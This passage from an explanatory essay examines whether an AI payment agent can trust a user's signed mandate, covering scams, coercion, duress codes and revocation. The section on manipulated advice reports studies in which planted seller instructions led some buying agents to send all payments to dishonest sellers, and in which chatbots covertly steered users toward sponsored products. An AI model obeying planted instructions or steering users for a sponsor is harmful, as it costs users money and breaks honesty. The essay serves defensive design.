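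Someone who buys the laptop with a British credit card can usually claim against the card company under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 if the seller doesn't deliver. If the seller asks the agent to pay by transfer instead and it agrees, the user loses that protection.

### When the agent's advice produced the mandate

The user may have chosen the laptop, the shops and even the £600 limit because an AI agent recommended them. If the agent was wrong, or somebody had manipulated it, the user signed based on bad advice. Even without intending to deceive anyone, the agent may have repeated a false claim from a listing, followed instructions that an attacker planted there, or favoured a product because the agent's provider was paid to promote it.

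People are poor at noticing when a chatbot steers their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22% of the time with the search engine, which gave those books better placement, and 61% of the time with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering, and adding labels to the sponsored books made no significant difference.

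The researchers told the chatbots to promote the books, so the result shows what an agent paid to promote products could do, not how often shopping agents do it. People may also resist a recommendation more when buying a £600 laptop than when buying a book. But users who accept a sponsored recommendation would sign a mandate for it just as readily, and nothing in the mandate would reveal the sponsorship.

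Sellers can influence the agent as well. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) sent AI shopping agents to a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, reviews and labels. The agents favoured products in the top row and those with the platform's endorsement, and were less likely to choose those labelled as sponsored. A second AI system, working for a seller, then made small changes to product descriptions to match the agents' preferences. In some cases this substantially raised the product's market share, even though the product itself had not changed.

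Microsoft researchers tested cruder methods in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. Dishonest sellers used fake credentials, false claims of popularity and planted instructions. The planted instructions led three of the buying models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to send all their payments to the dishonest sellers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method. Even without manipulation, the agents tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over good ones.

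These models are now more than a year old, and the gap between them suggests that training can make agents much harder to fool.

### Why spending limits don't make a purchase sound

AP2 lists "manipulated discovery", in which planted instructions lead a shopping agent to choose a malicious or poor product, among its threats. Its answer is that the limits in the mandate cap the damage, even if the model chooses badly. To see what this achieves, let $A$ again be the set of purchases that the mandate allows, $p(a)$ the price of a purchase $a$, and $v(a)$ what it is worth to the user. If the worst product is worth nothing, the user's loss satisfies

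$$p(a) - v(a) \le p(a) \le £600 \quad \text{for every } a \in A.$$

This holds however an attacker manipulates the agent, which makes it a valuable guarantee. But it gives no lower limit for $v(a)$. A good laptop at £580 and an empty box at £580 both satisfy it, and a manipulated agent may choose the box. (Delivery of something actively harmful, such as a laptop with spyware installed, could cost the user more than £600.)

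The guarantee is also weaker if the manipulation happened before the user signed. An attacker who influences the agent while it drafts the mandate can get a fake shop onto the list or raise the price limit, and the verifier will then enforce the attacker's terms. The cap on the £8,000 transfer is the full £8,000, so it protects the user's other savings but none of the money in the mandate.

Small losses also add up across users. An attacker whose listing fools 10,000 agents could take £6 million without exceeding anyone's £600 limit. Purchase scams already work like this. They make up 71% of all APP fraud cases, and their average loss is low.

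Davis Wright Tremaine explain that American law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. In a dispute over an AI agent's purchase, an early question will be whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. If the mandate allowed the purchase, the consumer may struggle to call it unauthorised, however bad the advice was.

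### Signs of a scam

The relying agent can look for signs of deception in the payment, in what the user has told it and in the seller's messages, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Scam it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user says the money is going to a "safe account" | Bank or police impersonation | The user has opened a savings account elsewhere |
| The account name doesn't match the payee | Impersonation or a redirected invoice | A typing error or a trading name |
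| The builder's bank details have changed | A redirected invoice | The builder has changed banks |
| The seller wants a bank transfer instead of a card | A purchase scam | A small seller wants to avoid card fees |
| The price is far below other shops' | A purchase scam | Clearance stock |
| One listing or sponsor is the only support for a recommendation | Manipulated advice | A new product with few reviews |

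The agent can investigate several of these without troubling the user. It can ask the user's bank whether the payee's name matches the account. It shouldn't rely on the invoice to confirm changed details, because criminals who get into a builder's email can alter the invoice. A phone number the user had for the builder before the invoice arrived is safer. If the agent's advice is in doubt, it should look up the product and seller again using sources the seller doesn't control, because rereading its earlier notes may only repeat the error.

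Earlier payments to the same payee don't rule out a scam. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average, and criminals often begin with small ones. The EBA and ECB found that transfers to payees on a customer's trusted list, which can skip strong authentication, had a fraud rate of about 0.004% by value in 2024, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. Thieves who got into customers' accounts may have committed some of that fraud.

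How much any sign should count depends on how often it appears in genuine payments. UK Finance describes the signs found in confirmed scams and gives no false-alarm rates, so an agent's developers would have to measure them on its own payments. Even a good sign produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. About 0.002% of European credit transfers, or 1 in 50,000, are fraudulent. Suppose that a sign appears in 90% of frauds and only 1% of genuine transfers. The chance that a transfer with this sign is fraudulent is

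$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.00002}{0.9 \times 0.00002 + 0.01 \times 0.99998} \approx 0.0018,$$

or about 1 in 560. An £8,000 payment to a new payee is riskier than an average transfer. If 1 in 1,000 such payments were fraudulent, the same sign would raise the chance to about 8%. That is far too low to accuse the user of falling for a scam, but high enough to justify a question before sending £8,000.

Instructions to keep a payment secret or lie about it are probably the best sign that the user was deceived, because a real bank has no reason to tell a customer to mislead its own staff. The agent usually won't hear the scammer's call, so it has to ask the user about it. Asking "Who gave you this account number, and did they tell you what to say if anyone asked?" is more likely to expose the lie than asking "Do you want to send this?", which would get the same yes that Mrs Philipp gave twice.

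## Whether the user was coerced or pressured

Mrs Philipp wanted to make her payment because she believed a lie. A user who sends £8,000 under threat may know who will get the money and that they won't get it back. They sign because refusing seems worse, or because someone has such a hold over them that they feel unable to refuse.

### Force, threats and undue influence

Force bypasses the user's decision. If a robber holds the user's finger against the sensor, the phone reports "user verified" although the user has approved nothing.

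A user under threat presses the sensor themselves to avoid something worse, but they may have other reasons too, so a payment that looks sensible can still be coerced. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), an Australian businessman signed a deed buying out his company's former chairman, who had threatened to have him killed. The businessman also thought the deal made commercial sense. The Privy Council set the deed aside because the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even if he might have signed without them.

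Hard bargaining isn't coercion. The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) compares what a person proposes to do with the normal and morally expected course of events. By that test, a builder can stop work until the user pays an overdue invoice without threatening them, but saying he'll break their windows if they don't pay is a threat.

In English law, undue influence is the abuse of someone's trust or dependence to get their agreement, and it may involve no threat. A widower who relies on his daughter for shopping and lifts may sign whatever she puts in front of him. If an agent asks whether he wants to make a payment, he may say yes and mean it.

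In all three cases the signature looks the same, because nothing in it records why the finger was on the sensor.

### How common coercion is

Cryptocurrency owners call a robbery for their keys a "wrench attack", after a cartoon in which thieves get past strong encryption by hitting the owner with a wrench. The security firm CertiK confirmed 72 such attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, with losses of about $41 million. France had 19 of them. Many victims never go public, so the true number is higher.

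Some robbers want only what is on the phone. In 2022 the Guardian described a man in London whose attackers held him against a wall, made him unlock an app with his face and sent themselves £6,000 in cryptocurrency. It is hard to tell from police figures how often this happens. Londoners reported about 117,000 stolen phones in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many owners were first forced to open a banking app.

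Abuse by partners is far more common. In a 2025 survey for the British charity Surviving Economic Abuse, 15% of women, equivalent to about 4 million, said that a current or former partner had economically abused them in the past year. Economic abuse includes withholding money and running up debts in the victim's name, and most of it doesn't involve a forced payment. Adams, Littwin and Javorka (2020) asked about debt created through coercion or fraud, which is closer to a coerced mandate. Of 1,823 women who had called an American domestic violence helpline, 52% said that a partner had put them in such debt. Women who call a helpline have probably suffered worse abuse than most, so this rate doesn't apply to users in general.

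If a relying agent suspects coercion, the person responsible is more likely to be someone who lives with the user than a stranger.

### Why a public check can't reveal coercion

A valid signature cannot establish that the user signed freely. Even if a mandate signed under pressure looked different, and anyone could detect the difference from the mandate, the signature and the public key, a coercer with the user's phone in front of them would have all three. They could run the same check and make the user sign again until the mandate passed.

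A warning therefore has to depend on a secret that the user shares with the verifier and that the coercer doesn't know. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) proves a version of this for online voting. In a large class of voting systems, including all the well-known designs, nothing can protect a voter from coercion in the last minutes of an election unless the voter and the authorities agreed on a secret beforehand.

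Qiao and colleagues' main example is Loki, a 2024 voting system that tried to do without such a secret. A Loki voter can vote several times, and each ballot includes a hidden list of the earlier ballots the voter cast freely. A coerced voter gives the coercer a wrong list, so the server ignores the coerced ballot. But people's voting histories are predictable, especially early in an election, so a coercer can try the likely lists until one works. They support this argument with data from Estonian elections. Payment history would be an even worse secret, since a partner may read the user's bank statements.

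A mandate could carry a hidden warning in an encrypted field that only the user's bank can read. Every mandate would need this field, normally with the message "no alarm", and the encryption would have to make a warning look the same as "no alarm". AP2 allows extra fields but defines none for duress, and none of its four error codes covers it. An error code would be a poor place for a warning because it goes back to the agent, where the coercer might see it. Mastercard's overview of its format doesn't mention a duress signal.

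The signed receipts that AP2 requires also let a coercer, such as a controlling partner, verify that the user obeyed. Designers of voting systems try to prevent this by making them "receipt-free", which means that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026) lists this kind of harm as a threat to privacy under the name "undesired non-repudiation", where someone can't deny using a credential although they need to.

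### Duress codes

A duress code is a second PIN or password that appears to work normally but secretly sends a call for help. Burglar alarms have used them for years. An employee whose code is 1234 might enter 1243 if an intruder forces them to switch off the alarm. The alarm stops, and the security company calls the police.

Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), assume a coercer who knows how the system works, can watch the victim type, can make them log in repeatedly, and can choose the order of the passwords. One real password and one duress password are not enough against such a coercer. If a cash machine gives out marked notes in response to the duress PIN, a robber can demand two withdrawals with two different PINs, and one of them must produce clean notes.

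Their answer is to lock the account whenever someone enters two different valid PINs within a set period, in either order. The robber then gets only one attempt. If the victim has to write down the real PIN and $k$ duress PINs, and the robber picks one at random, the chance of picking the real one is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or one half with a single duress PIN. The lock has a weakness, though. If the robber knows that the victim used the real PIN an hour ago, a PIN that triggers the lock must be a duress PIN.

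Locking the account works only if the coercer has to leave. A partner can wait until it unlocks, or use the lock to keep the victim from their own money. For coercers this persistent, Clark and Hengartner propose a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words serve as a duress password, so the victim never runs out of them. A typing error is less likely to raise a false alarm because mistyped words usually aren't in the dictionary.

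All these schemes assume that the server is honest and that the user can set up the codes away from the coercer. They also fail if the coercer can make the victim reset the password. Banks have doubted that the codes would help in practice. When staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for cash machines in 2010, none of the banks they consulted had ever installed them.

### Fake keys in elections

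Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), gave the first full definition of coercion resistance. They describe it as a game. A coercer orders a voter to hand over their voting key, and the flip of a coin decides what the voter does:

- If the voter resists, they hand over a fake key and secretly vote with the real one.
- If the voter submits, they hand over the real key and don't vote.

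The coercer may cast votes with the key they received, and then has to guess which of these happened. Their guess will sometimes be right by luck, and the published totals may help. The system is coercion-resistant if watching it in operation gives them practically no further advantage, so that

$$\left|\Pr[\text{right guess in the real election}] - \Pr[\text{right guess from the totals alone}]\right|$$

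is negligible.

In their scheme, each ballot contains an encrypted copy of the voter's key. After voting closes, a group of vote counters shuffles the ballots and compares the encrypted keys with an encrypted list of genuine ones, without decrypting either. They throw out ballots with fake keys and never learn who cast them. Only a majority of the counters acting together could tell a fake key from a real one.

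The scheme assumes that voters register without the coercer's interference, can vote anonymously later, and aren't under constant watch. It also assumes that the coercer is uncertain how other people will vote. If the coercer knows that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote reveals how the coerced voter voted.

Because of that last condition, the idea transfers badly to payments. An election hides each vote in a total, but a robber who demands £8,000 can check their own account. If the money hasn't arrived, they know that the user resisted. A payment system could meet Juels and colleagues' definition and still give the user no protection, because the coercer can learn from the outcome alone whether the user complied.

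Deception is more useful when the coercer can't see the result at once. A partner who makes the user sign an open mandate might not learn for days that the bank has blocked it. Neither AP2 nor Mastercard's format provides fake keys. A bank that added them would have to accept the fake key, return a convincing receipt and keep up the pretence.

### Delays and limits set in advance

Delaying a payment makes the user safer from a robber who can't wait until the next day. In 2021, after criminals in São Paulo began kidnapping people to make them send money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the central bank capped transfers between individuals at 1,000 reais (then about $180) from 8 pm to 6 am. Customers could ask for a higher cap, but banks had to wait at least 24 hours before granting it. Some cryptocurrency services offer "vaults" that release money only after a similar wait.

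A delay doesn't require the victim to lie or remember a code under stress. It depends on the coercer knowing about it and giving up, but a kidnapper might hold the victim for longer instead. It also does little against a partner, who can wait.

The £600 limit in the laptop mandate doesn't protect the user in this way, because a coercer who is present at the signing can dictate both the limit and the expiry date. A mandate can also include a start time, since AP2 allows any claim from the credential format it builds on, but the coercer could tell the user to leave it out. A limit helps only if it is in place before the coercion starts and somebody other than the user, such as the bank, enforces it and is slow to lift it. Neither AP2 nor Mastercard's format provides such a limit, but neither prevents a bank from adding one.

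### Forced withdrawals in US law

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer" without actual authority, as Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E Disputes & Fine Print* (2026) explains. Someone who withdraws cash at gunpoint starts the transfer themselves, with their own card and PIN. A literal reading of the definition would leave them to bear the loss.

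However, the Federal Reserve's official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, treats a cash machine transfer as unauthorised if somebody used force to make the consumer start it. Under this rule, a payment can be unauthorised even when the right person uses the correct credentials.

The comment mentions only cash machines. A neighbouring comment covers transfers by someone who obtained the means of access through robbery or fraud. If a robber takes the user's phone and signs a mandate, that comment probably applies. If the robber forces the user to sign it, neither comment clearly applies, although the victim's position is the same.

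Victims of abuse fare worse. Under the commentary, a consumer who gives a relative a card and permission to use it is fully liable if the relative takes more than the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Someone afraid of their partner may not dare to tell the bank.

### *Etridge* and the duty to inquire

English law has dealt with a similar problem in home loans. When a husband's business needs money, his wife may sign a charge over the family home as security for the bank. The courts have had to decide whether the bank can enforce that charge if he pressured her into signing. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, the House of Lords (2001) decided eight appeals together and set out what banks must do.

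A bank is "put on inquiry" when circumstances require it to take precautions, even if it has no evidence of wrongdoing. Casemine's *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* summarises these circumstances as any case in which a non-commercial guarantor, typically a spouse, offers security for the borrower's debts. The bank can recognise such a case without assessing the marriage, because it only has to notice that one person is taking on a risk for another's benefit and that their relationship isn't a business one.

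An ordinary joint loan doesn't trigger the duty, but many loans are mixed. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* to the leading cases. In that case, a couple borrowed jointly, and about a tenth of the loan paid off the man's own debts. The Supreme Court held in June 2025 that a lender is put on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays one borrower's debts.

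Once on inquiry, the bank should take these steps:

1. Write to the wife directly, explain that it wants a solicitor to advise her so that she can't later dispute the charge, and ask her to name one.
2. Send the solicitor the financial details, including the purpose of the loan and the husband's existing debts.
3. Tell the solicitor if it suspects that somebody has misled her or that she isn't acting freely.
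4. Wait for the solicitor's written confirmation that she has received advice.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face without her husband present, explain the risks in plain language, make clear that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead.

If the bank follows these steps, it can normally enforce the charge, but that doesn't mean the wife signed freely. She may have understood the loan and signed out of fear. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, accepted that the procedure wouldn't eliminate undue influence, only ensure that a wife understood the basic elements of the deal.

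### How far an agent can follow *Etridge*

The trigger suits an agent because it depends on facts that may appear in messages and account history, so the agent doesn't need to detect fear in a text message. If the £8,000 is to pay off a partner's credit card, for example, the user bears the cost and someone close to them benefits.

Such a check would need a narrower trigger than the banks have. People pay for things for their families every day, and Lord Nicholls thought it absurd to presume that every gift from a child to a parent resulted from undue influence. If an agent questioned every birthday present, users would soon tap through its questions without reading them. The trigger could reasonably depend on how large the payment is relative to the user's savings and whether they could get the money back. The laptop would rarely trigger the check, even if it were a present for a partner.

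The agent also can't hold the private meeting that the *Etridge* procedure depends on. It may not know who else is reading the conversation, or even who is typing. A message such as "I'm alone and happy to do this" is weak evidence, because a controlling partner could have written it. Paying a solicitor to hold the meeting makes sense for a mortgage but not for a £580 laptop. For a payment that would take most of the user's savings, the agent can suggest a conversation with the bank's staff, who can arrange to speak to the user alone.

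The most useful practice to borrow from bank guarantees is making the check routine. A bank that asks every guarantor to see a solicitor accuses nobody of coercion, and a wife can truthfully tell her husband that the bank requires it. A fixed check on all large payments to new payees would let a user under pressure give the same explanation.

### Signs of coercion, and the danger of revealing them

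Possible signs of a robbery include a user raising a transfer limit, adding a payee and emptying the account within minutes, perhaps at night and far from home. Several accounts may also pay the same new payee in quick succession. A scam can produce this pattern too, as can a legitimate purchase such as a car.

Control by a partner or relative takes longer to show. Most of the user's wages may be transferred each payday to an account they can't use. They may ask the agent for proof of every purchase because someone else "will want to see it", or mention needing permission to spend small amounts. Their writing style may change when they discuss money. A couple who have agreed that one of them will manage their money can show much the same signs, so the agent should give more weight to signs that the user objects or is afraid.

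Secrecy is especially easy to misread because it can be a sign of a scam, but an abused user may also hide payments while saving to leave. If the agent treats a small transfer to a new account in the user's own name as suspicious and sends an alert to a shared tablet, it could reveal the plan to the abuser.

Asking "Is someone forcing you to do this?" on the user's phone is risky because, if the coercer is reading, the user has to say no and may be punished for raising suspicion. The agent should keep its suspicion out of notifications, order notes, shared histories and any memory it might later repeat. It also shouldn't explain its doubts to whoever asks why a payment is late, because that person may not be the user.

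A call to the user's workplace is safer, especially if they have said in advance when they can talk. Contacting a relative or the police without the user's agreement could make things worse, since the relative may be the abuser's ally, or the police may make a visit that the user can't explain.

Even a polite refusal can endanger a user who has a robber beside them. The robber may blame the user for the delay, and the user's life matters more than the £8,000. If the agent holds the payment, it should give a reason that is true and applies to everyone, such as "Payments over £5,000 to new payees wait until tomorrow". The provider must already have that rule in place, because a coercer who discovers that the agent made up an excuse may punish the user.

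## Whether the user still wants the action

Suppose the user did sign the laptop mandate on day 0, understood it, and was neither deceived nor coerced. The signature records what they did that day. If the user buys another laptop on day 6, the signature will still look exactly the same on day 9, when the agent finds a machine for £580.

### From "once said" to "wants now"

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) gives rules for working out what the recipient of a signed message is entitled to believe. Three of these rules lead from the laptop mandate to the purchase. Let $A$ be the relying agent, $U$ the user, $K$ the user's public key, and $X$ the statement "the user wants a listed laptop for up to £600". The premises are above each line and the conclusion is below it.

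The message-meaning rule covers what the signature check provides:

$$\frac{A \text{ believes } K \text{ is } U\text{'s key} \qquad A \text{ sees } X \text{ signed with } K\text{'s private half}}{A \text{ believes } U \text{ said } X}$$

"Said" means that $U$ sent $X$ at some time, possibly long ago, and believed it then. The nonce-verification rule moves from the past to the present:

$$\frac{A \text{ believes } X \text{ is fresh} \qquad A \text{ believes } U \text{ said } X}{A \text{ believes } U \text{ believes } X}$$

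A statement is fresh if nobody sent it before the current exchange began. Finally, the jurisdiction rule lets the agent act on what the user believes:

$$\frac{A \text{ believes } U \text{ controls } X \qquad A \text{ believes } U \text{ believes } X}{A \text{ believes } X}$$

"Controls" means that $U$ is an authority on $X$, as people normally are on what they want. Without evidence of freshness, the agent can't apply the second rule and so can't reach the third, which leaves it knowing only that the user once said they wanted a laptop.

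Burrows and colleagues found this mistake in a draft of X.509, the standard for digital certificates. The draft suggested that the recipient needn't check the time on the opening message in one version of the login exchange. An intruder could then resend someone's old message, draw that person into a separate exchange, and get them to sign the random number that would make the old message look new.

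A random number can also provide good evidence of freshness. If the relying agent picks one on day 9 and the user signs it together with the terms, the user must have signed after the agent picked it. The laptop purchase includes a signature from day 9, but it comes from the agent's own key, so it is not evidence of what the user wants.

The logic doesn't settle how recent a mandate must be to count as fresh, so somebody has to decide when the present begins. It treats everything since the exchange began as the present and holds beliefs fixed throughout. If the exchange began when the user signed the mandate, the mandate is still fresh on day 9, and the logic rules out by assumption that the user has changed their mind.

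### Three ways for a mandate to go out of date

The user may have changed their mind, perhaps because they would now rather spend the money on a holiday. This can happen without any change in outside circumstances, so the agent can learn of it only from what the user says or does, such as asking about tablets or saying they are worried about their bank balance.

A purchase may no longer suit the user because their circumstances have changed, even if their tastes haven't. For example, a friend may have repaired their old laptop, their employer may have supplied a new one, or the manufacturer may have launched a better model at the same price. A user who hasn't heard about the better model could say they still want the purchase, then change their mind an hour later. The agent has been watching the market and may know about the new model before the user does, so it should mention it when it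 asks whether they still want to buy.

The user may have revoked the mandate without the party checking it knowing. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains why this is a problem for website certificates. The issuer can remove a revoked certificate from the place where it publishes them, but web servers and others keep their own copies, which look as valid as they did before. Copies of a revoked mandate also look unchanged.

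The payment formats do little about revocation. AP2's verification rules don't mention it, and none of its error codes is for a revoked mandate. UCP has seven error codes for mandates, including one for an expired mandate but none for a revoked one. A user can tell the agent to stop, and a well-behaved agent will discard the mandate. But AP2 is designed to treat every agent as a potential attacker, so it is odd for cancellation to depend on the agent's cooperation.

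### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | How long a revoked mandate stays usable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until it expires | The user has to sign again if the task takes longer |
| One-time use | Until the first purchase | Payment firms have to keep track of what the agent has used |
| Status list | Until the verifier fetches the next list | Somebody has to publish the list, and every verifier has to fetch it |
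| Live check | Seconds | A service has to be running at every purchase, and it learns about each one |

Short expiry is the only one of these that also helps when the user has changed their mind without telling anyone. AP2's advice to allow no more time than the task needs is easy to apply to one of the protocol's examples, buying two concert tickets as soon as they become available. If sales open at 10 am on Friday, the mandate can expire by lunchtime. The advice doesn't give an expiry time for another example, buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, because nobody knows when or whether that will happen.

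Mastercard's range of 24 hours to 30 days sets firmer limits, but even 24 hours is long for a quick errand. If the agent needs an hour and the user cancels at the end of it, the mandate remains usable for another 23 hours. If a user changes their mind on day 2 of a 30-day mandate, it remains usable for another 28 days. A series of shorter mandates would reduce this risk, and each new signature would be new evidence that the user still wants the action. But people who have to renew every few days may start approving out of habit, as users of coding agents do.

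One-time use prevents an agent from using the same permission for a second purchase, but it doesn't protect the laptop buyer who lost interest on day 6 from the first. AP2 also leaves part of the enforcement optional, since it allows payment firms to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to.

A status list is a signed file that records which mandates users have revoked. If its publisher updates it weekly, a revocation takes up to seven days to reach a verifier, and three and a half on average. An AP2 mandate can point to such a list through a field in its credential format.

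A live check looks up the mandate with a central service at the moment of purchase. EMVCo (2026), the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft of a similar system on 1 September. Its "Intent Services" would let payment firms register a user's permission, look it up, and keep a shared record of its current state. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly grocery budget, where a fourth purchase may exceed the limit even though the card is still valid. The same record could show whether the permission was still active. The draft was open for comment until 30 September, and adoption is voluntary.

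Even a perfect live check can reflect only what the user has reported. It detects revocations, but a mandate will still appear as "active" if the user has lost interest and forgotten about it. Only fresh confirmation from the user addresses this directly, and that requires their attention.

### Who should decide how fresh is fresh enough

In the 1998 paper *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence for it must be, because they run the risk if the decision to accept it is wrong. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment no more than a day old. An issuer that publishes its list of revoked certificates once a week can't meet that requirement.

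Rivest wanted the signer to supply the evidence, and thought the simplest form of evidence was a newly issued certificate. For a mandate, that means a new signature from the user.

The argument needs some adjustment here, because in Rivest's account the party accepting the certificate bears the loss, whereas the relying agent spends someone else's money. If the user no longer wants the laptop, the user pays for it, or the shop or bank does if it has to give a refund. The agent therefore should not relax the requirement on its own. The user has some say through the expiry date, although the agent normally drafts it, and a shop or bank that might have to refund the payment can reasonably ask for more recent evidence of what the user wants.

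An expiry date is a crude way for users to express what they want. Rivest proposed certificates with two dates. Until the first, the issuer guarantees the statement. Between the two, the statement is probably still true, and a careful recipient may ask for a newer certificate. After the second, nobody should accept it. The laptop buyer could guarantee the mandate for two days and mark it as probably still true until day 14. An agent could then buy a returnable £20 mouse on day 9 without asking, but look for newer evidence before spending £580 on a non-returnable laptop.

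### How many users have changed their minds by day 9

Suppose that 10% of users who sign a mandate like this one change their minds within 14 days, and that they do so at a constant rate. The figure is an assumption, chosen to show the method. Of the users who still want the laptop, the same fraction drops out each day, so the share who have changed their minds by day $t$ is

$$p(t) = 1 - 0.9^{\,t/14}.$$

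On day 9 this gives $1 - 0.9^{9/14} \approx 0.065$, or about 6.5%.

Some of those users will have told the agent to stop. If half of them did, and the message always arrives, then the agent should lower its estimate when it has heard nothing. The share of silent users who no longer want the laptop is

$$\frac{0.065 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.065 \times 0.5} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4%. Silence is worth less if cancelling is difficult or if the user has forgotten that the mandate exists.

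A constant rate suits changes that are equally likely on any day. People who sign on impulse may regret it by the next morning, so the rate starts high and then falls. For other purchases the rate rises. For instance, a student waiting for a laptop becomes more likely to give up and borrow one as the start of term approaches. Replacing the exponent $t/14$ with $(t/14)^k$ gives a constant rate when $k = 1$, a falling rate when $k = \tfrac12$, and a rising rate when $k = 2$.

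| Time since signing | Falling rate | Constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 9 days | 8.1% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| 14 days | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 days | 14% | 20% | 38% |

The choice of pattern makes little difference on day 9, because all three patterns agree on the figure for day 14, but it matters a great deal for much earlier or later days. A developer who measures cancellations over two weeks and then extends mandates to 30 days could be badly wrong about the extra 16 days.

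A smooth curve does not account for sudden events, and the agent's purchase may coincide with one. The agent has been waiting for the price to drop, and shops often cut prices because a newer model has come out, which is also a good reason for the user to reconsider. If a launch is three times as likely to have happened when the user has lost interest as when they haven't, learning of one raises the probability that the user has lost interest from 6.5% to about 17%. The day 9 average over all users is therefore too low for those whose laptop has just become cheaper because of a launch.

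The laptop's rate should not be used to estimate the chance that the user has changed their mind about the £8,000 transfer, signed four minutes ago. It would put that chance at about 1 in 50,000, but it is based on how people feel about laptops over a fortnight, and a person who has just sent a large sum may have second thoughts within minutes.

### Approvals signed early and used later

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, using approvals they had collected beforehand. An ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. A durable nonce, a Solana feature intended for uses such as offline signing, keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

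BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how thieves prepared to take over Drift, a platform controlled by a council of five. Any two members could approve a change with immediate effect. By 23 March the thieves had apparently tricked two of them into signing transactions with durable nonces. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which happened to invalidate those signatures, but by 30 March the thieves had obtained new ones. They waited until Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal on 1 April, then submitted the saved approvals about a minute later and gained control of the platform. They emptied it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

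Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that the council pre-approved transactions that would happen weeks later. On BlockSec's timeline, however, the approvals that worked were at most five days old, well within the life of an ordinary open mandate.

The council members never knowingly agreed to hand over Drift, so they hadn't changed their minds. Their mistake was so expensive partly because the approvals they signed didn't expire. With ordinary transactions, the thieves would have had to submit each approval within about 90 seconds, where anyone watching the blockchain could see it. These approvals they could keep private and submit when they chose. A member who became suspicious couldn't simply withdraw a signature, because only whoever controlled the nonce could cancel it.

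An open mandate is harder to abuse in this way because only the named agent can use it, and only within the limits. But an attacker who has taken over that agent can also choose when to act, which could be any time in the 30 days that a 30-day mandate lasts.

Replacing the council member on 27 March unintentionally cancelled every approval given under the old arrangement. A good revocation system should also cancel existing approvals when there is a change in who holds authority. Payment firms could apply the same rule when a user reports a lost phone or closes a joint account.

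### When an agent's authority ends in law

Instructions to human agents can also go out of date. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, lists the events that end an agent's authority. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, these include revocation by the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and circumstances from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". For example, if a landowner asks an agent to sell a field for $50,000 and somebody finds oil under it a week later, the agent loses the authority to sell at that price even if the owner has said nothing.

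That rule fits the relying agent well. If the agent knew that the user's employer had just supplied a laptop, it can't excuse an unwanted laptop purchase by pointing out that nobody revoked the mandate.

Other people may be able to rely on the authority for longer. Under the Restatement, the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Even after that authority ends, the principal can be bound to someone who reasonably believes that it continues. An English court reached a similar result in *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A husband had let a tradesman believe that his wife could buy goods on his account, and then became insane. The tradesman, who didn't know, kept supplying her, and the court held the husband liable for the bill.

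The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that more than half of US states have adopted, similarly lets anyone who acts in good faith under a power of attorney hold the principal to the result, provided they didn't actually know that the power had ended. Under the Act, an agent's authority doesn't lapse just because time passes, unless the document sets a limit. An old power of attorney therefore has the same legal force as a new one, even though the principal is more likely to have changed their mind.

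Both texts were written for human or corporate agents, and under the Restatement's commentary a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. Courts may still apply their rules to AI agents. If they do, a shop that receives a valid mandate and knows nothing more could keep the sale, while the company behind the agent could be liable for ignoring information its agent had.

### Users who want to bind their later selves

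So far, newer evidence of what the user wants has always outweighed older evidence. Some users sign a mandate specifically to prevent that. For example, someone with a gambling problem might sign a mandate to move £300 into savings every payday, add "If I tell you to stop, ignore me," and then tell the agent to stop on the next payday.

More up-to-date information won't help here, because the agent already knows what the user wants today. By the logic of Burrows and colleagues, the difficulty is now in the jurisdiction rule. The agent has to decide whether the person who signed or the person now objecting has authority over the £300.

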